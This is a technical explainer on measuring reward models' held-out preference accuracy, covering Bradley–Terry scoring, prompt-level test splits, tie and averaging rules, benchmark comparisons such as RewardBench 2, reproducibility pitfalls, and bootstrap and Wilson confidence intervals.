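# Held-out preference accuracy for reward models: measuring it, putting an interval on it, and judging what it shows

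## What a reward model is and what its accuracy measures

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models train reward models because almost anyone can choose between two answers, but nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer helpful or clear. They can then use the scores where asking a person would be too slow. For example, they can choose among several candidate answers, filter training data, or train the language model itself by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

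The usual check on a reward model is its preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response was preferred. The comparisons form a held-out set if the developers used none of them to train the reward model or to choose between versions of it.

### From comparisons to scores

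For each prompt, a person sees two responses and picks the better one. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that developers ask people to choose between answers rather than write one because judging is far easier, and people can often spot the stronger of two answers when they could not have written it themselves. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced them to favor one response, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous language models, allows ties. In practice, almost everyone reduces the judgment to one chosen and one rejected response, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one are recorded the same way.

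These labels are judgments, and reasonable people may disagree about them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context and time pressure among the things that shape them, and adds that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A reward model trained on such labels will learn the same bias.

To build the reward model, developers usually copy an existing language model and swap its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, for a layer that outputs one number. They read off that number at the end of the response. What remains is to connect scores with choices, and for this most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength $p$ and set the probability that the first item beats the second at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$,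 where the score $r$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ gives

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_1-r_2))}.$$

If the first response scores 2.0 and the second scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the first. A difference of 0.1 gives 0.52, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the model so that the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. The penalty (the "loss") for one comparison is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability of the choice the person made. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the response with score 2.0 and 1.31 if they chose the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and Lambert, in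 *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature."

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-n, which means sampling n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the developer then trains the language model further on the responses that were kept. In reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, produces responses, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In all of these uses the reward model scores responses that no person has looked at, so it matters how well it agrees with people on comparisons it was not trained on.

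### Accuracy uses only the sign of the difference

For $N$ held-out comparisons, with $y_i^+$ the preferred and $y_i^-$ the rejected response to prompt $x_i$, the accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and as 0 if it doesn't. So the only thing that enters the count is whether the difference between the two scores is positive. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) contrasts this sign with the signed margin, meaning the difference itself: the sign is simple, bounded and statistically stable, but it discards the strength of the preference.

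The toy example below shows how much gets lost. It lists invented margins (preferred minus rejected) for two reward models, X and Y, on the same four comparisons.

| Model | Margins on the four comparisons | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −3.0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Y | +3.0, +3.0, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

X has the higher accuracy, but its scores only slightly favor the person's choice in the three comparisons it gets right, and in the fourth they imply a probability of only 0.05 for the person's choice. Y's two errors are near-ties. Y is the better model for anyone who wants to read the scores as probabilities, even though its accuracy is lower.

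Accuracy also stays the same if every score is multiplied by 100, although the probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula would then move to nearly 0 or nearly 1. Because accuracy depends only on how a model ranks the responses, we can use it to compare reward models whose raw scores would be hard to compare directly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses accuracy to compare the kind of reward model described above with an "implicit" kind, whose score comes from how much more probable a response is under one language model than under a reference model.

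Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt changes neither the reward model's accuracy nor its training loss. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 have the same difference as 2.0 and 1.0, so they give the same ranking, the same Bradley–Terry probability and the same loss. Training therefore doesn't determine the constant, which can differ between prompts. A response that scores 12 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

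This matters for rejection sampling, for which Lambert describes two ways to select responses. A developer can keep the best response to each prompt, which requires only that the order within each prompt be right. Or the developer can pool the responses to all prompts and keep those with the highest scores. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, keeping the top five overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another. He warns that this method can favour easy prompts. It also relies on scores being comparable across prompts, and high preference accuracy is not evidence that they are.

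Accuracy needs a rule for ties, where both responses get the same score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) uses the strict inequality above, which counts a tie as an error, while Razin and colleagues award half a point. The choice rarely matters for scores with many decimal places, but a broken reward model that returns the same score for every response has an accuracy of 0 under the strict rule and 0.5 under the half-point rule.

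### Why accuracy became the usual check

A developer really wants to know whether the reward model leads to a better policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the ultimate test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, had each reward model pick preferred and rejected responses from the resulting 128,000, and trained a separate copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's picks. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days, alongside some untrained baselines, and collected 12,190 human votes. They did this for only nine reward models because it was expensive.

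Measuring a reward model's accuracy takes far less work than training a policy with it, so researchers can examine more models this way. A test set of 1,000 comparisons requires 2,000 scores and no training, and the same human labels can be reused for the next candidate. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of more than 100 reward models and ran PPO training with 17.

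Accuracy also suits the way reward models are trained, because the loss treats each comparison as a classification problem with two possible answers. Early work on reward models mostly reported accuracy on the validation data of earlier RLHF projects. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, March 2024) introduced RewardBench, which ranked over 80 models by accuracy on a common set of comparisons. A year later, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still described accuracy as the primary way of evaluating reward models.

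Accuracy is only an indirect measure of what developers care about. Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward model stands in for human preferences, and its accuracy stands in for the quality of the policy. Besides held-out accuracy, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration (whether responses with a predicted 73% chance of being preferred win about 73% of the time) and the behaviour of whatever the developer builds with the scores.

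### Sampling error, with a coin

An accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons, and a different batch would have given a somewhat different number. Suppose a bent coin lands heads with probability 0.70, but nobody knows this. One person tosses it 100 times and gets 66 heads, and another tosses it 100 times and gets 73. Their estimates of 0.66 and 0.73 differ from the true value only by chance, and this difference is called sampling error.

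The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. For $n$ independent tosses of a coin with probability $p$ of heads it is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.70$, the standard error is 0.046 for 100 tosses and 0.0145 for 1,000. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tosses. In practice nobody knows $p$, so people use the observed share of heads instead.

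For a reasonably large number of tosses, a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. Getting 70 heads in 100 tosses gives an interval from 0.61 to 0.79, and getting 700 in 1,000 gives one from 0.672 to 0.728. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't. If many people each tossed the coin 1,000 times and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

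Each comparison corresponds to a toss, and the reward model scoring the preferred response higher corresponds to heads. An invented test set has 1,000 comparisons without ties, drawn from 400 prompts. Reward model A is correct on 700 of them and reward model B on 720, so their accuracies are 0.700 and 0.720. The coin formula gives A a standard error of 0.0145 and an interval from 0.672 to 0.728.

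That interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes independent tosses, but many of the comparisons share a prompt. A reward model that misjudges one pair of answers to a tax question is more likely to misjudge another pair of answers to the same question, so the 1,000 comparisons carry less information than 1,000 independent tosses would. The bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by redrawing the test data many times, can take this into account. Methods of this kind don't correct for bad labels. A million comparisons labeled by hurried annotators would give a tiny standard error, but the accuracy would still only measure agreement with those annotators.

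### Four questions about one number

People ask at least four different things of an accuracy like A's 0.700, and an answer to one of them doesn't settle the others.

Scores unrelated to the labels would be right on about half of the comparisons, so chance accuracy is 0.5. (It is 0.25 when the task is to pick the best of four responses, as in most of RewardBench 2.) Beating chance is the easiest standard to meet, and a large test set makes it easier still. With 40,000 independent comparisons, an accuracy of 0.51 would be four standard errors above chance.

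A reward model's accuracy can be compared with that of a simple rule as well as with chance. If people in the test set tend to prefer longer answers, a rule that always picks the longer response will score above 0.5 without taking the answers' meaning into account. A reward model that clearly beats chance but does no better than this rule may have learned little except to prefer longer answers.

Reward model B was correct on 20 more comparisons than reward model A. Both were tested on the same comparisons, so the strength of the evidence that B is more accurate depends on how often one model was right where the other was wrong. Their separate confidence intervals don't contain that information.

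Test-set statistics alone can't establish whether a reward model is good enough for its use, because that depends on what the developer will do with the scores. Picking the best of four chat replies puts much less pressure on a reward model than a long run of reinforcement learning, in which the policy can drift towards any kind of response that the model scores too highly. Malik and colleagues concluded from their training runs that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF.

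## Building the test set and computing the accuracy

Computing a preference accuracy requires deciding which comparisons to hold out, which models write the responses, how to handle ties and how to average. Each choice can change the result by more than 0.02, the difference in accuracy between the invented reward models A and B.

### Splitting by prompt

Choosing test comparisons at random can inflate the measured accuracy when several comparisons share a prompt. Suppose people compare three responses to the same tax question, and prefer P to Q, Q to R and P to R. If the first two comparisons land in the training data and the third in the test set, a reward model that has fitted the first two scores P above Q and Q above R. It must then score P above R, so it gets the test comparison right even if it has learned nothing that carries over to other questions.

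Information can also leak when the responses are all different. The model may learn from the training comparisons which filing deadline is correct and then recognize that deadline in the test responses. The test accuracy is then too high, because in use the model will mostly score responses to new prompts, where knowing that deadline doesn't help.

If comparisons are drawn at random, almost every test comparison has a sibling (another comparison from the same prompt) in the training data. Suppose every prompt has four comparisons and each has a 10% chance of going into the test set. A test comparison then has no sibling in the training data only if its three siblings also go into the test set, which happens with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. Even with two comparisons per prompt, 90% of the test comparisons have a sibling in the training data.

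The remedy is to split the data by prompt instead of by comparison, so that everything belonging to one prompt stays on the same side of the split. Chats with several turns should be split by whole conversation. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) held out whole conversations when they tuned their reward models. They also removed 99 training comparisons whose first message opened a conversation in their validation data.

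Checking for identical prompts misses some duplicates. HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated responses, has 519 validation prompts, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted only 511 distinct opening messages, and 509 once they ignored capitalization and spacing. Catching rewordings requires comparing meanings. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and kept one prompt from each group of close neighbors. Whoever builds the test set has to choose the threshold for closeness, and loosening it removes more rewordings but also discards more distinct questions.

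All of this assumes access to the training data, which people who test other developers' reward models often don't have. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored 21 released models, 16 of which came without a statement on whether their developers had trained on HelpSteer2. Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility" for their benchmark but point out that they can always collect fresh votes. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, which protects against leakage until developers start training on the published benchmark.

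### A separate set for choosing between versions

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Developers also try several learning rates, data mixtures and random seeds, and then pick one version. If they pick the one with the highest accuracy on the test set, that accuracy overestimates how well the model will do on new comparisons, because they've partly selected for luck.

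If 20 versions of a reward model all have a true accuracy of 0.70 and are tested on 1,000 comparisons, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.0145. If their sampling errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.727 on average, which is 0.027 too high. Versions of the same model tend to get the same comparisons right, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can easily be as large as the difference a developer is trying to detect.

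A developer needs three groups of prompts: one for training, one for choosing between versions, and one for a single test at the end. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried 24 settings for each of their two main training methods and chose between them using 667 comparisons from 609 conversations. They then retrained with the chosen settings on all 6,667 training comparisons and tested on other data.

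Public benchmarks make this discipline hard to keep, since everyone can look at the test results as often as they like. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They suspect that outside developers had optimized for the older benchmark. To a lesser degree, Malik and colleagues also selected on test scores. For each combination of base model and training data, they list the run that did best on RewardBench 2 across settings and seeds, so these figures are probably a little high.

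### Who writes the responses and who labels them

Ideally, the test responses resemble those the reward model will score in use. A developer who wants to pick the best of several answers from one policy would sample both responses in each test pair from that policy. Frick and colleagues did something similar in a second part of their benchmark. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model and checked them against known answers, so the reward model has to find the correct response among others written in much the same style.

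If the responses come from different models, a reward model's bias toward certain models affects its accuracy. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, the model they were built from, slightly higher than other reward models did. A test set with responses from only one or two model families could therefore favor some reward models, which is why RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models.

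How the worse response was produced also affects the measured accuracy. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues got some wrong answers by instructing a model to insert subtle errors and others by collecting mistakes that models made on their own. The reward models were worse at detecting the natural mistakes. A test set that contains only inserted errors would probably overstate how well a reward model detects natural ones.

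For questions that also set an exact instruction (such as avoiding the letter u), they took all four responses from the same model. Otherwise a response could follow the instruction but be worse in every other way than one that ignored it, and it would be unclear which deserved the higher score.

The label can come from the person who asked the question, a hired annotator, another language model or a computer program. In RewardBench 2, programs check whether a response follows an exact instruction. For factual questions, GPT-4o first sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two models disagreed. This removes many wrong labels, but it probably also removes some of the hardest questions. Human labels are noisy too, which limits the accuracy any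 reward model can reach.

### Half credit for tied scores

With the half point that Razin and colleagues award for a tied score, the formula for accuracy over $N$ comparisons becomes

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) = r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]\Big).$$

The half point is what a fair coin would earn on average if it broke the tie.

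The same idea applies when the task is to pick the correct response out of four. The model earns a full point if the correct response alone has the highest score, 1/2 if it ties for highest with one other response, 1/3 if it ties with two, and 1/4 if all four tie. Malik and colleagues use this scoring when a language model acts as the judge and rates each response from 1 to 10, because such judges often give several responses the same rating.

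A tied score means the reward model scored both responses equally even though people preferred one. This is different from a human vote of "tie", where there is no preferred response and the formula doesn't apply. The table shows the effect of three possible rules on ten invented comparisons. The reward model gets six right and two wrong, and the other two are ties.

| Rule for the two ties | Accuracy | Highest possible accuracy if the ties are tied scores | Highest possible accuracy if the ties are human votes |
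|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Count each as half | 7/10 = 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Count each as wrong | 6/10 = 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Dropping is the sensible choice for human ties, because the other two rules cap the accuracy a reward model can reach. It removes the same comparisons for every reward model, so their accuracies remain comparable. Frick and colleagues leave out human ties when they compute accuracy. Dropping ties also means that the accuracy covers only comparisons where somebody saw a difference. Human ties can be common. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski dropped 1,911 of HelpSteer2's 8,677 training comparisons, or 22%, because they were ties.

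Counting a tie as half correct is better than dropping the comparison. If ties were dropped, a reward model could raise its accuracy by giving equal scores whenever the choice is hard, and two reward models would be measured on different sets of comparisons.

Whether ties get half credit or none matters most when scores are coarse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two Claude models to rate each response with a single digit ten times, then averaged the ratings. One model still tied 27% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the other tied 36%. If 36% of the comparisons in a test set are ties, the accuracy can be at most 0.64 when ties count as wrong and 0.82 when they get half credit.

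Zhou and Li give no credit for ties on their benchmark. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an accuracy of 0.44 when it rated each response separately and 0.58 when it judged the responses as a list. Ties probably explain at least part of why the first accuracy is below 0.5, which would normally suggest that the model prefers the wrong responses.

### Averaging over comparisons, prompts or categories

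The formula above gives every comparison the same weight, so prompts with many comparisons dominate. A prompt with six responses yields 15 possible pairs, whereas a prompt with two responses yields only one. The alternative is to compute an accuracy for each prompt and average these:

$$\text{accuracy over prompts} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{c_p}{n_p},$$

where $P$ is the number of prompts, $n_p$ is the number of comparisons for prompt $p$ and $c_p$ is the number that the reward model gets right (with half credit for ties). The first average estimates the chance of success on a comparison drawn at random from the collection. The second estimates it for a prompt drawn at random, followed by one of its comparisons. If every prompt has the same number of comparisons, they're equal.

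Averaging over categories works the same way, and here the results can differ a lot. Malik and colleagues score each of six domains and report the plain average. The domains range from 102 to 495 prompts, so a prompt in the smallest domain counts almost five times as much as one in the largest. The top reward model in their table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, has an overall score of 84.1. Weighting each domain by its number of prompts would raise the score to 88.7.

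The averaging rule can change which model scores higher. The table gives the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, and a smaller Skywork reward model. The last row is calculated from the published domain scores.

| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| Math | 183 | 89.8 | 77.0 |
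| Safety | 450 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Ties (several correct answers) | 102 | 81.1 | 72.9 |
| Average over domains | | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| Average over prompts | | 80.4 | 84.4 |

Gemini leads when domains count equally because it does much better on exact instructions and math, which have few prompts, while Skywork leads when prompts count equally because it does better in the three largest domains. Both averages are valid, but a developer whose users mostly ask for general writing and information might care more about the one that counts prompts equally. They should choose between them before seeing the results.

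### Crowd votes and curated answers

Most test sets for reward models either use people's votes or pair correct responses with incorrect ones. To build the vote-based part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark released in October 2024, Frick and colleagues began with 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, sampled so that each of 20 language models appeared about equally often. After removing duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, they drew 16,038 comparisons from what was left. These came from 6,120 people and cover more than 121 languages, with English making up 55%. They favored language models trained with RLHF because they expected those models' responses to be harder for reward models to tell apart.

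RewardBench 2, published by Malik and colleagues in 2025, has six domains. In five of them, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model succeeds if it gives the correct response the highest score. The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The result there depends on whether the model scores all correct answers above all incorrect ones, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

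| | PPE human votes (Frick and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 16,038 comparisons | 1,865 prompts |
| Task | Choose between two responses | Pick the correct one of four (five domains) |
| Chance level | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Source of labels | Visitors voting on answers to their own prompts | Programs, language models and manual checks |
| Overall result | Accuracy without human ties | Plain average of six domain scores |

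Each approach has a good argument for it. Frick and colleagues wanted prompts and preferences from real use, without the biases of a language-model judge or a small group of experts. Malik and colleagues object that votes are subjective, and that a benchmark built on them encourages developers to optimize for those particular tastes. A set with right and wrong answers avoids much of this subjectivity, but it can't measure whether a reward model gives the higher score to whichever of two correct answers people would rather read.

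An accuracy of 0.70 is therefore 40% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy on the set with two responses, since $(0.70-0.50)/0.50 = 0.40$, and 60% of the way on the set with four, since $(0.70-0.25)/0.75 = 0.60$.

Picking one of four is harder than choosing between two because the correct response has to score higher than all three others. A reward model that wins each of these three comparisons with probability 0.70 picks the correct response 70% of the time if its losses always fall on the same prompts, 10% of the time if no two losses fall on the same prompt, and 34% of the time ($0.70^3$) if the losses are independent. In practice the losses overlap to some degree, because a correct response with an unusually low score is likely to lose to several others. Zhou and Li measured both kinds of accuracy for 24 reward models on the same responses. The best accuracy was 0.70 for choosing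 between two responses and 0.49 for picking one of four.

The labels also affect what counts as a high accuracy. On the human votes, an accuracy of 0.70 would have beaten every entry in the list Frick and colleagues published in 2024, where the best reward model reached 0.666 and a group of language-model judges reached 0.686. A year later, 0.70 on RewardBench 2 would have been too low for Malik and colleagues' list of 21 top models.

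Malik and colleagues also tested 17 of their own reward models on both sets. Three did poorly on RewardBench 2. The other 14 scored between 49.8 and 72.6 there, but between 59.5 and 63.5 on the human votes. The ranking could also change. One model led another by 68.5 to 60.0 on RewardBench 2 but trailed it by 61.8 to 63.5 on the human votes. A two-point difference may therefore be small on RewardBench 2 but cover half the range of these 14 models on the human votes.

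### Getting the same number twice

One would expect the same reward model to get the same accuracy on the same test set every time. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a case where it didn't. A user of the RewardBench software had scored one model on 985 comparisons three times and changed only the batch size, which is the number of texts the computer processes at once. The accuracies were 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480. (The model was trained to score harm, so it's no surprise that it agreed with the preference labels less than half the time.)

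Lambert, who writes Interconnects, found several causes. One was the chat template, the fixed text and markers that software wraps around a prompt and its response. A reward model is trained on texts in one template, so texts in another are unfamiliar input. Another cause was truncation, which cuts long texts to a maximum length and sometimes removed the end marker, where the software reads the score. Lambert turned truncation off, changed where the software adds filler to short texts, and used the correct template. The harm model's accuracy then stayed between 0.452 and 0.461 for batch sizes from 1 to 20.

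Some faults were in the underlying software. With one type of model, five identical copies of a text in the same batch received scores from −2.74 to −1.98, without any warning. Many public reward models also had the wrong number of outputs in their settings, so it was unclear which output was the score. One common tool for spreading work over several processors can add or remove test comparisons, which is a good reason to check that $N$ still matches the size of the test set.

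Changing the batch size changed the accuracy of even a reward model that Lambert considered strong and correctly set up. It got 753 of the 985 comparisons right (0.764) with a batch size of 1, 759 (0.771) with 5 and 764 (0.776) with 20. Computers store scores with limited precision, and small rounding differences can reverse the order of two responses with nearly equal scores. Higher precision reduced the differences but didn't remove them. These runs don't support Lambert's suspicion that models with larger margins between the scores of preferred and rejected responses would be more stable. The strong model had an average margin of 2.64 and its count changed by 11, while an older model with a margin of 0.82 changed by 10. He concluded in Interconnects that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable for most results.

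More recent checks are somewhat more reassuring. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recomputed twelve published results for seven reward models on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Their results differed from the published ones by at most 1.0 point, with a median difference of 0.35. When they rescored three models on another type of graphics processor, using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher.

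Rounding can create ties between scores. The 16-bit format bf16 has gaps of 0.0625 between neighboring numbers from 8 to 16, so software that stores scores in bf16 turns both 12.01 and 12.02 into 12.0.

Larger discrepancies seem to come from how people feed text to the model and which output they read. The results in *Poolwise* agreed well with published ones, except for ArmoRM, a reward model with several outputs. For its combined output, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got a result within 1.2 points of the published one on RewardBench but 4.8 points below it on RewardBench 2.

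They also tested how omitting the end-of-text marker affects the usual drop in a reward model's score when a response appears under an unrelated prompt. Omitting it shrank the drop by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations of the scores in four of the five models whose template includes the marker. Omitting the marker at the start changed the drop by at most 0.12 standard deviations.

Anyone comparing two reward models should therefore score both in the same software setup, with each model's own template, rather than take one accuracy from a leaderboard and compute the other themselves. Saving the score of every response also lets other people apply a different tie or averaging rule without running the models again.

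### The invented test set

In a hypothetical example, the developers of a chat assistant collect prompts from its users, remove near-duplicates and set 400 prompts aside for testing. They train reward models A and B on a second group of prompts and use a third to choose the checkpoints. For each test comparison, they sample two new responses from their policy, so no response appears twice. One annotator labels each comparison and must pick one of the two responses, so there are no ties.

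Each prompt has one, two, three or four comparisons, with 100 prompts at each number, for a total of 1,000 comparisons. The developers score both models with the same software and precision, and neither model produces a tied score.

| Comparisons per prompt | Prompts | Comparisons | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 74 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 148 | 146 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 210 | 216 |
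| 4 | 100 | 400 | 266 | 284 |
| Total | 400 | 1,000 | 700 | 720 |

Averaged over comparisons, A has an accuracy of 0.700 and B has 0.720. Averaged over prompts, A has 0.716 and B has 0.725, so B's lead shrinks from 0.020 to 0.009. B's lead comes from the prompts with three or four comparisons, which have less weight when averaging over prompts. Before scoring either model, the developers decided to average over comparisons, so they report 0.700 and 0.720.

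## Putting a bootstrap interval on one accuracy

The developers can't collect thousands of new test sets to see how much reward model A's accuracy of 0.700 would vary between them. The bootstrap instead draws test sets at random from the 1,000 comparisons they already have.

### The percentile bootstrap, step by step

The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, has five steps:

1. Mark each of the $N$ comparisons 1 if the reward model got it right, 0 if it got it wrong and 1/2 if both responses had the same score.
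2. Draw $N$ marks at random, returning each mark to the pool before drawing the next.
3. Average the drawn marks to get the accuracy on one redrawn test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and save every accuracy.
5. Sort the saved accuracies. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile (the value with 2.5% of them below it) to the 97.5th.

```
marks = [1, 0, 1, 1, 0.5, ...]        # one per comparison
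repeat 10,000 times:
    redrawn = draw N marks with replacement
    save average(redrawn)
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved averages
```

The reward model scores each response only once, so the 10,000 repetitions usually take seconds. Returning each mark to the pool is essential because otherwise every redrawn test set would contain the same 1,000 comparisons and have an accuracy of exactly 0.700. When marks are returned, a redrawn set repeats some comparisons and leaves out about 37% of the original 1,000.

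The ends of the interval vary a little from one run of the bootstrap to the next. For reward model A, their standard error is about 0.0004 with 10,000 repetitions and 0.0012 with 1,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses 10,000 because the quality of a bootstrap interval depends heavily on the number of repetitions.

### How wide the interval is

If the comparisons are independent, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the coin formula. Each draw from A's marks has a 0.70 chance of being a 1, so the number of 1s in a redrawn set varies exactly like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin with the same chance of heads. The standard deviation of the redrawn accuracies is therefore $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30/1000} = 0.0145$, apart from a small error because there are only 10,000 repetitions. The percentiles fall within about 0.001 of the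 formula's endpoints, 0.672 and 0.728.

For a single accuracy on independent comparisons, the bootstrap adds nothing to a one-line calculation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that people commonly use the bootstrap, but considers it unnecessary for large evaluations unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

The table shows the width of the interval at an accuracy of 0.70. The last row uses the same number of comparisons as the human-vote set by Frick and colleagues.

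| Independent comparisons | Half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.610 to 0.790 |
| 300 | 0.052 | 0.648 to 0.752 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.672 to 0.728 |
| 3,000 | 0.016 | 0.684 to 0.716 |
| 16,038 | 0.007 | 0.693 to 0.707 |

With 100 comparisons, the interval is wider than the range from 0.65 to 0.75. One can choose the size of a test set in advance by solving the formula for $n$. A half-width of $h$ requires $n = 1.96^2\,p(1-p)/h^2$ comparisons. At an accuracy of 0.70, that's about 2,000 comparisons for ±0.02 and about 8,000 for ±0.01.

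If the reward model often gives tied scores, $p(1-p)$ overstates the variance of the marks, because a mark of 1/2 is usually closer to the average than a 0 or a 1 is. Suppose a reward model gets 60% of 1,000 comparisons right and 20% wrong, and ties on the other 20%. Its accuracy with half credit is 0.70, but the variance of its marks is 0.16 instead of 0.21, so the half-width is 0.025 instead of 0.028. Miller found the same mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which used $p(1-p)$ for scores that could be fractional. He recommends computing the variance directly from the marks. The bootstrap also accounts for ties, since it redraws the marks themselves.

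### Small test sets and accuracies near 1

The coin formula is unreliable on small test sets because it computes the standard error from the observed accuracy instead of the true one. If a reward model gets all 20 comparisons in a category right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since every redrawn set also has an accuracy of 1.

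The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every true accuracy $p$ for which the observed accuracy $\hat p$ is at most 1.96 standard errors away, and it computes the standard error from $p$:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the two ends, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

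The extra terms pull the middle of the interval towards 0.5, and they shrink as $n$ grows.

| Right | Coin formula | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.499 to 0.901 | 0.481 to 0.855 |
| 17 of 20 | 0.694 to 1.006 | 0.640 to 0.948 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 to 1 | 0.839 to 1 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.610 to 0.790 | 0.604 to 0.781 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.672 to 0.728 | 0.671 to 0.728 |

Bowyer and colleagues compared several kinds of interval on simulated test sets, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 test sets with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the coin formula contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, but Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals that treat all accuracies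 as equally likely beforehand.

This result is less worrying for an accuracy near 0.70 than it sounds. The average of 92.5% includes true accuracies close to 0 and 1, where the coin formula does worst. With 100 comparisons and a true accuracy of exactly 0.70, the binomial distribution gives the formula's interval a coverage of 95.0% and Wilson's 93.7%. With a true accuracy of 0.95, the formula's coverage drops to 87.7%, while Wilson's is 96.6%. (Coverage jumps up and down a little because the number of correct comparisons must be a whole number.)

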